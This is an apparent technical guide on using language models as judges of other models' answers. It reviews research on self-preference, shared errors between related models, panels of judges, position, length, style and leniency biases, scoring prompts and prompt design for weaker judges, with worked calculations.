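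A bias towards the better model does little harm when the aim is to rank models. Even the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose more answers from the better model in over 90% of pairs of models. The judges were much less useful for choosing between individual answers. Keeping whichever answer Llama 3.1 70B preferred raised accuracy by an average of only 0.3 percentage points over the better of the two models, and using Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge raised it by 0.9 points. Having the judge answer the question itself and then taking the majority answer among the three worked at least as well on average.

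### Self-preference, deserved and undeserved

In the last row of the table, the wrong answer was the judge's own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that it grows in proportion to a model's ability to recognise its own text. One proposed explanation, which doesn't require recognition, is that judges give higher marks to text to which they assign a high probability. Language models assign a high probability to their own writing, so they would favour their own answers and anything written in a similar way. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training affect how strong the bias is.

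A model that prefers its own answer may be right, however. To distinguish this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

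Most of the strong judges' self-preference was deserved. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer on these questions, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer on 95 such questions and the wrong one on five. If it chooses its own answer on all 95 and on four of the five, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself, or 96%, are deserved, even though it missed four of its five mistakes.

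Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that even this method can mistake poor judgment for self-preference. A judge gets a question wrong because it finds the question hard, so it might vote for any model's wrong answer to it. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the opponent the same, and measured how much the judge's probability of voting for the wrong answer changed.

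On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 points more than it gave another model's wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave another model's. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, in which the judge scored another model's wrong answers, and much of that excess came from larger models.

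The control may not fully account for those larger models. A strong model's wrong answers are more convincing than a weak model's, so a strong judge might prefer its own mistakes for that reason alone. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar ability. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones. They also tested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference, as Chen and colleagues had found. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and for Qwen judges the bias tended to rise.

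Poor judgment on hard questions is enough to make a weak judge overrate itself. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let *w* be the share of these that it awards to itself, and *u* the share of the remaining comparisons that it wrongly awards to itself. Its win rate by its own verdicts then exceeds its true win rate by

(1 − a) × u − a × (1 − w)

If *w* is 80% and *u* is 50%, a judge that deserves to win 40% of its comparisons overrates itself by 22 points (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2). A judge with the same *w* and *u* that deserves to win 80% underrates itself by 6 points. Evaluators should therefore leave the judge out of any ranking it produces, especially if it is one of the weaker models.

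### Does self-preference fall as models improve?

Most everyday requests have no known correct answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure self-preference on such requests by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' equally good answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

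LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large open model, chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of these comparisons. As a baseline, the researchers gave it equally good pairs of answers by other models, and it chose any given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time. They measure self-preference as the difference, which here is 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in both orders 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral.

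Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Of the 20 models, 13 could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Six of these favoured themselves, four disfavoured themselves and three were roughly neutral. A widely read account of the study, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), correctly reported that smarter models were not fairer, but its claim that greater ability often came with more bias is hard to reconcile with these results for individual models.

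Some of the pairs that the method treats as equal are probably unequal, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines "equal". However, three human experts agreed with the classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for its stylistic preferences. These average out of the baseline because it covers each pair of other models' answers from both sides. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

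Very weak judges can look unbiased because their choices are inconsistent. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped. It also picked the better of two clearly unequal answers only 51% of the time. A bias figure therefore means little without a test of whether the judge can tell good answers from bad.

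### Mistakes that related models share

Leaving the judge out of the ranking doesn't remove the advantage of models that resemble it. Common training can make two models more likely to share a wrong answer, so the judge passes more of a similar model's mistakes even if it doesn't favour that model's style. Suppose a judge solves half of the questions and grades only by checking whether an answer matches its own. If the judge and the graded model give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, instead of 10%, the judge's TNR falls from 95% to 70%.

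Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's similarity to the judge affects the marks it receives in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used 8,707 difficult questions from many subjects, each in a multiple-choice and a free-text version. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its choices matched the judge's.

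Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers corrected for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. For two independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with *n* options, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1). If both are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they choose the same option on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

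As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, above Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but their multiple-choice scores were 41% and 51% respectively.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This was partly justified, because similar models were often more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. It was at least 0.60 for all four judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters and at most 0.45 for those with 32 billion or more. Small judges, which are the most likely to be weaker than the model they grade, were therefore among the most affected. The researchers note that proving similarity causes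 higher scores would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Choosing a judge from another developer may become less effective over time. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five ability groups, pairing only models from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The models date from early 2025 or before, so it is uncertain how large the effect is among current models.

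For now, a judge from another family still seems the better choice. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check answers on nine sets of questions, from grade-school maths to Sudoku. Like Zhou and colleagues, they measured how much the share of correct answers rose when only the answers the judge accepted were kept. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. If the judge rejects 60% of the wrong ones, about 85% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 15 points. If the judge is related to the model and rejects only 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 6 points.

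Checking answers from other model families brought the largest gains, and checking one's own answers the smallest. Judges with higher solve rates wrongly accepted more answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Some of this contrast probably reflects model strength rather than family, since a strong judge's own mistakes are harder to spot than those of the many weaker models in other families. But Lu and colleagues also found that the gain fell as the judge's solutions and those of the model it checked became more alike, which supports the idea that similarity itself matters.

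Models from different developers can also be related through their training data, because many developers train models on text written by other models. If the judge is the model that wrote that text, a descendant or ancestor of it, or another member of its family, the judge may reward traces of its own style. Researchers call this *preference leakage*. Tech Times notes that outsiders can rarely check for it, because most developers don't disclose where their training data comes from.

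### What a panel of judges adds

As a remedy, Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace the single large judge with a panel of several small models from different families. They reported that such panels did better than single large judges on six datasets. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's 1785 theorem. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added. If independent judges were each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right 78.4% of the time and a majority vote of five 83.7%.

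Independence is the weak point. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 examples, the majority label of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

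effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the examples and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar sets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. According to Kohli, the 2024 result differed because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat. Someone without labelled examples doesn't know which judge is best, though, so a panel can still protect against an unlucky choice. People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that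 many people would accept. But on a test of choosing between two answers, the nine judges were again worth only about two votes.

Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so which judges are on a panel matters more than how many there are. Three judges with a correlation of 0.161 between each pair would be worth 2.3 votes, slightly more than all nine together.

Asking one judge several times is an even poorer substitute for independent opinions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries formed by sampling the same model repeatedly with extra randomness. On a difficult set of 419 pairwise comparisons, the correlation between votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with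 five.

This small rise, the study's most striking figure, illustrates the problem poorly because the judge was right less than half the time, and five independent votes from such a judge would lower accuracy to 43.1%. The researchers' predictions of accuracy for all their single-model juries are better evidence. When they assumed independent votes, their predictions were typically off by about 8 points on this set and 9 on another. Correcting for correlation between votes reduced the typical error to under one point on both.

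The correction treats each question as having its own chance of a correct vote. With uncorrelated votes, that chance is the same for every question. With highly correlated votes, it is close to 0% on some questions and close to 100% on the others, so repeating the vote changes little. If *p* is the accuracy of one vote and ρ is the correlation, the chance varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with

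s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p × s, β = (1 − p) × s

For three votes, the probabilities of a correct majority are

all three right: α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)]

exactly two right: 3α(α + 1)β / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)]

If a judge has an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.7, as for the MiniMax juries, then *s* is 0.429, α is 0.3 and β is 0.129. All three votes are right 60.3% of the time and exactly two are right 10.1% of the time, so the majority is right 70.4% of the time. With three independent votes, the majority would be right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives the following results for other correlations.

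| Correlation between votes | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.4 (about the level among Kohli's nine judges) | 70% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| 0.7 (repeated votes, MiniMax) | 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 (repeated votes, Qwen3) | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have. Better ways of combining the votes are unlikely to close this gap. Kohli tested established methods that give more weight to better judges, and even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

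A panel of weak judges can also miss more of a strong model's mistakes than a single judge would, because weak judges accept most of these mistakes and majority voting amplifies whatever each judge does more than half the time. Suppose three judges each accept 95% of correct answers and reject 17% of wrong ones, the TNR that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B on a stronger model's maths mistakes. The table compares a majority vote with a stricter rule that passes an answer only if all three accept it.

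| Rule | Correlation between votes | Correct answers accepted (TPR) | Wrong answers rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 95% | 17% |
| Majority of three | 0 | 99% | 8% |
| Majority of three | 0.4 | 96% | 15% |
| All three must accept | 0 | 86% | 43% |
| All three must accept | 0.4 | 90% | 31% |

A majority vote of the three judges catches fewer mistakes than a single judge, even if the judges err independently. Requiring all three to accept an answer catches many more mistakes but also rejects some additional correct answers. The stricter rule is therefore better for finding a strong model's errors, provided the judges are different enough to disagree.

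## Order, length, style and leniency: biases under a plain prompt

A panel can cancel out its members' separate mistakes, but not biases that most of them share. Under a plain prompt, which asks for a verdict without special precautions, a judge may respond to the order, length or formatting of the answers, and it may accept an answer whenever it is unsure. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google now advises businesses to audit their judges for such biases.

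The usual test for bias is to change something that shouldn't matter and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change anyway if the judge were given the same prompt twice, so a careful test also measures how often that happens. The direction of the changes also matters, because a judge can be unstable without favouring either side.

### Order

To measure *position bias*, researchers swap the two answers and count the pairs on which the judge changes its choice. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on a share f₁ of the pairs, and whichever comes second on a share f₂. If there are no ties,

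flip rate = f₁ + f₂

net preference for the first position = f₁ − f₂

Weak judges tend to have higher flip rates. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues tested eight judges on the same 419 difficult LLMBar pairs they used for their juries. The worse answer in each pair has some superficial appeal. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 12% to 15% of the verdicts of four much stronger MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, flip rate and accuracy had a correlation of −0.957. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge that changes its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy over both orders therefore can't exceed 100% minus half its flip rate.

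Question difficulty also matters. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 judges on MT-Bench and on the harder JudgeBench. These are some of the results.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
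| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The average flip rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3%, but the two strongest judges became slightly more stable. A likely explanation is that a judge chooses by position when it can't identify the right answer. This will often happen when a weaker judge grades a stronger model, so a low flip rate on easy questions is weak evidence that the judge will be consistent in that setting.

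Random variation explains only part of why verdicts change with order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found that one judge of edited images, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed, but only 10.5% when it received the same prompt again.

On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Norman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a position-bias score of 0.125, the second highest of their 21 judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), one of three papers with that title, concludes that position bias is now negligible. Its five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a net preference of at most 0.04 for either position. But its test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could avoid showing a preference just by detecting that the answers were the same.

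The standard control for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep a winner only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls, and *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that the control filters unstable verdicts without resolving them. With a flip rate of 60.9%, at most 39.1% of the pairs keep a winner. The dropped pairs are likely to be the hard ones, which matter most when two models are close.

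Randomising the order is another control, and it takes less compute. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 19% of pairs regardless of content and judges the rest fairly. A model whose answer always comes first would win 59.5% of its comparisons with an equally good rival. With random order it would win about 50%, although many individual verdicts would still be wrong.

Removing the effect of order doesn't make judges agree. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare four models' summaries of 200 articles. Even with both orders combined and ties allowed, the judges agreed on single comparisons only modestly more often than chance, though they ranked the four models similarly. When comparing the summaries on separate criteria, most judges reversed their verdicts mainly on informativeness and seldom on fluency or coherence.

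### Consistent but biased

Evaluators often check a judge by giving it the same prompts several times, but Norman and colleagues found that a poor judge can look excellent on this test. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of 17 judges, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with itself, but the worst position bias of 21 judges, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest repeat reliability and the second-worst position bias.

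The two results are compatible because repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeat reliability, although its verdicts would contain no information about the answers. Qwen 3 8B is a milder case. Its repeat reliability on JudgeBench was 0.979, but swapping the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts, and its agreement with the correct labels (kappa) was only 0.289.

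Flip rates alone don't show the direction of a bias. On MT-Bench, swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts and 18.1% of MiniMax M2.7's, but their position-bias scores were 0.192 and 0.020. MiniMax M2.7's changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, while Qwen 3 8B's mostly favoured one position. This reading assumes the published scores are the net preference f₁ − f₂. Norman and colleagues instead define them as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. Without ties, that distance could be no more than half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B's score is about equal to its flip rate.

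*Judging the Judges* (Shi and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, separately measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, whether its choice stays the same when the answers swap places, and whether it favours one position. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeated runs as well as a swap test. If repeat reliability is above 0.95, they advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

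### Length

*Verbosity bias* is harder to measure because a longer answer may also be a better one. Yang and colleagues therefore added a fixed, harmless passage of padding. Their bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so the stronger judges were much less affected but not immune.

Soumik instead compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge was supposed to call each of the 50 pairs a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

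| Judge | Verbosity bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length more than the cheaper Flash did, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily less biased towards length. With 50 pairs, the two negative scores may be little more than chance. Some of the preference for longer answers may be deserved, because an expanded answer can explain more. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content.

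Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges and suggest that evaluators using standard pairwise prompts no longer need to prioritize it. They measured the bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for every judge. It was about 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two most biased judges in Soumik's test.

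In ordinary answers, length varies together with content, and some long answers are thorough while others ramble. A near-zero correlation between length and score can therefore hide a preference for padding if the judge also penalises poor long answers. Adding text while keeping the substance the same tests for this preference more directly, and the results give good reason to keep checking for verbosity bias.

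Evaluators can also correct for length after the judging. Dubois and colleagues introduced such a method, the length-controlled win rate, in 2024. In simplified form, it fits the judge's verdicts to

log(P / (1 − P)) = q + β × d

where *P* is the chance that a model wins, *d* is how much longer its answer is, β is the effect of length and *q* is the model's advantage at equal length. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons has a left-hand side of 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of this, 0.11 remains, and the corrected win rate is about 53%.

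This correction adjusts the overall score but does not identify which individual verdicts are doubtful. If the better model's answers are longer because they cover more, the fitted effect of length will include some of that quality, so the correction can also remove deserved credit.

### Style

Most bias tests start from a list of suspected biases. In *Auditing the Judge*, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University instead started from cases where people and judges disagreed, and used their system, HUB-J, to find features that might explain the disagreement. They then took cases where the judge and people had agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and measured how often the judge reversed its decision. Each reversal therefore put the judge at odds with people's original decision.

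The search used 1,830 cases from five public datasets. In each case, the human assessors all agreed with one another and disagreed with the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives these average reversal rates.

| Feature of the rewritten answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
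| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's own figures show that 28.6% applies only to lists, although its summary calls it the average across all five features. That average is about 16%. Of the five features, lists affected GPT-4o most, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. This can be consistent with Soumik's near-zero verbosity score for the same model, because a judge can change many verdicts without favoring longer answers overall.

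Some reversals may not be errors. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list, or giving it a practical focus, may change its content as well as its style. The smallest reversal rates, around 8%, may also include verdicts that would have changed if the same text had been graded again.

Soumik's style test isolates formatting more cleanly because each pair had the same content, once in plain prose and once in markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown by 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B by 0.40 and GPT-4o by only 0.10. These scores are averages over both orders, so position can't explain them.

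People may also find markdown easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o preferred it in 53%. The sample is small, but most of the judges favored markdown much more than the annotators did. GPT-4o reacted strongly to lists in *Auditing the Judge*, though, so it doesn't ignore presentation in general.

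Style can distort a comparison between models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. The judge's choices were partly associated with surface style. The same judging method had agreed well with people in an earlier study, so agreement on older texts didn't guarantee good verdicts on newer models' output.

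*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 types of bias, including length, position and sentiment, and found that capable judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several.

A simple control is to convert both answers to plain text before judging. This removes headings and bold type, but leaves tone, jargon and the choice to present ideas as a list. It is also unsuitable when the user asked for a particular layout.

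*Auditing the Judge* corrects verdicts statistically. It estimates each feature's effect by regression and subtracts it from the judge's preference, without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, this method repaired about 31.8% of the shifts caused by the biases. If it worked equally well on every feature, the average reversal rate for lists would fall from 28.6% to about 19.5%. Unless evaluators remove the bias, models trained on such a judge's scores may learn to write longer, more formal and more heavily structured answers whether or not people prefer them.

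### Leniency

A *lenient* judge accepts an answer when it is unsure. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024) measured this tendency using nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges saw lists of acceptable answers. Human graders agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so the right verdict was rarely in dispute.

The researchers describe a judge with two numbers. It gives the right verdict with probability *c*. In the remaining cases it accepts the answer with probability *l*, its leniency, whether or not the answer is correct. Hence

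TPR = c + (1 − c) × l

TNR = c + (1 − c) × (1 − l)

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives *c*, so *c* is Youden's J, the factor by which a judge shrinks the gap between two models. If *c* and *l* are the same for every graded model, leniency raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't affect that gap. The table applies the formulas to the published estimates.

| Judge | c | l | TPR | TNR | Score for a model that is right 50% of the time | Score for a model that is right 90% of the time |
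|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 100% | 66% | 67% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 74% | 61% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 81% | 57% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% | 55% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% | 52% | 87% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% | 40% | 67% |

A judge's score is exactly right when the graded model's accuracy equals *l*. The judge overrates models below that level and underrates models above it. Lenient judges therefore overrate weak models most, while their scores for strong models can look accurate even though the judges miss many mistakes.

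Thakur and colleagues conclude that small judges are more lenient, but the estimates of leniency (*l*) don't follow size closely. Llama 3 70B has a higher *l* than Llama 3.1 8B, and JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained to judge, is strict. Small judges accept more wrong answers mainly because they are unsure more often (a lower *c*).

Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every question, and several judges, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of these correct. They suspect that a judge faced with an irrelevant reply may instead grade one of the acceptable answers listed in the prompt. Judges were better at rejecting a reply that repeated the question. Some made the opposite mistake and rejected answers copied word for word from the list of acceptable answers.

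Even the best judges often accepted vague answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. When a question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, for example, the researchers counted "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as too vague because it left out the numerals after the names. Some people would accept that answer, so part of this failure comes from a strict marking rule.

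Many newer judges are still lenient on harder tasks. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, then had all 14 check the feedback. Most models accepted nearly all the valid feedback but rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A high Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer a model's answers, didn't predict good checking.

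The most direct test for leniency is to give the judge answers known to be wrong, which should include plausible mistakes as well as dummy replies. Evaluators can reduce leniency by letting a few rejections outweigh many acceptances. In the Singapore study, a majority vote cut the largest error in a model's estimated score only from 17.6% to 14.8%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that a "minority veto", under which a few rejecting judges are enough to fail an item, cut the largest error to 2.8%. Like a rule requiring unanimous acceptance, a veto can also fail correct answers, especially to hard questions.

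### Numerical scores

Pointwise grading avoids position bias between two answers, but details of the scoring prompt can shift the scores. While testing a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed that adding an example of a four-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers.

They then ran a controlled test with five judges and four sets of answers. The baseline prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5, described the scores in ascending order and included no reference answer. They kept the question and answer the same and changed only the order of the descriptions, the labels for the scores, or whether the prompt included a reference answer marked as worth five points. The table shows the share of the 2,780 scores on one set, BiGGen Bench, that changed.

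| Judge | Descriptions in descending order | Letter grades instead of numbers | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 36.5% |

Reordering the descriptions or relabelling the scores usually had a small effect, and affected the small judges most. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points and Qwen3-8B's by an average of 0.53. The GPT-4o scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average.

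A reference answer gives the judge new information, so a changed score may be a better one. The larger effect on GPT-4o therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4o is more biased. The other two columns are better measures of bias, although they may include some changes that would have occurred if the judge had scored the same prompt twice.

Using exactly the same prompt for every model prevents these details from giving one model an obvious advantage, but the level of the scores remains somewhat arbitrary. An average of 4.1 under one prompt and 3.9 under another doesn't show that a model got worse, even if the criteria are worded the same. A team that changes its scoring prompt needs to regrade the earlier answers before comparing results.

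### Upgrading the judge

Stronger judges are less sensitive to order and padding, so replacing the judge may help. Yang and colleagues tested moving to a larger Qwen3 model and to a newer MiniMax release, but only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B gave a reliable gain in accuracy. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also helped on a sample of everyday comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

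Later steps brought smaller or inconsistent changes. Qwen3-32B scored 67.8% on LLMBar, but on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it scored 76.9%, below the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 77.9%. Pairwise accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next. The researchers tested for significance only between neighbouring versions, so several small gains could still add up to a real improvement.

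The best judge also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. A judge that matches people's preferences well may therefore be a poor choice for checking whether answers are correct.

Upgrading the judge can also reduce one problem and worsen another. On JudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.603, against 0.283 for Llama 3.3 70B. But in Soumik's tests, Gemini's preference for markdown was nearly twice as strong as Llama's. If a team switched from Llama to Gemini, models that use markdown could rise in its rankings even if their answers hadn't changed.

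## Writing the prompt for a weaker judge

Rewriting the prompt costs less than replacing the judge and can repair some faults. A prompt can define what counts as correct, set the form of the verdict, and require the judge to check an answer before accepting it. But it can't supply skill the judge lacks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in eight set-ups. In all eight, its accuracy on a set of hard pairwise comparisons was below the 50% expected from guessing.

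### A plain prompt and an improved one

The two prompts below ask a judge to grade an answer to the same question. They are illustrations, not tested templates. The plain prompt gives no criteria:

> Question: Find every real number x for which |x − 3| = 2x.
>
> Answer: [the graded model's answer]
>
> How good is this answer? Give a score from 1 to 10.

The improved prompt defines the verdicts, gives an example and asks for a check:

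> You are grading an answer to a maths question. The answer is CORRECT if it lists every solution and no other values. Otherwise it is INCORRECT, even if the method is good.
>
> Example: for the question "Find every real number x for which x² = 9", the answer "x = 3" is INCORRECT because it leaves out −3.
>
> Question: Find every real number x for which |x − 3| = 2x.
>
> Answer: [the graded model's answer]
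>
> 1. Solve the question yourself.
> 2. Substitute each value from the answer into the equation and check whether the equation holds.
> 3. If your result differs from the answer's, find the step that causes the difference. Either result may be wrong.
>
> Ignore the answer's length, layout and tone. End with a line that says only CORRECT or INCORRECT.

Suppose the graded model answers "x = 1 and x = −3". Routine algebra produces both values, so a judge that only reads the working may accept them. But putting −3 back into the equation gives 6 on the left and −6 on the right, so the only solution is x = 1. The judge can catch this error in step 2 even if it made the same one in step 1.

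Solving the question first helps only as far as the judge can solve it, as GPT-4o's false rejections on hard questions showed. Step 3 is meant to stop a weaker judge from treating its own result as the answer key. Many questions have no equivalent of step 2, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or on information someone else supplies.

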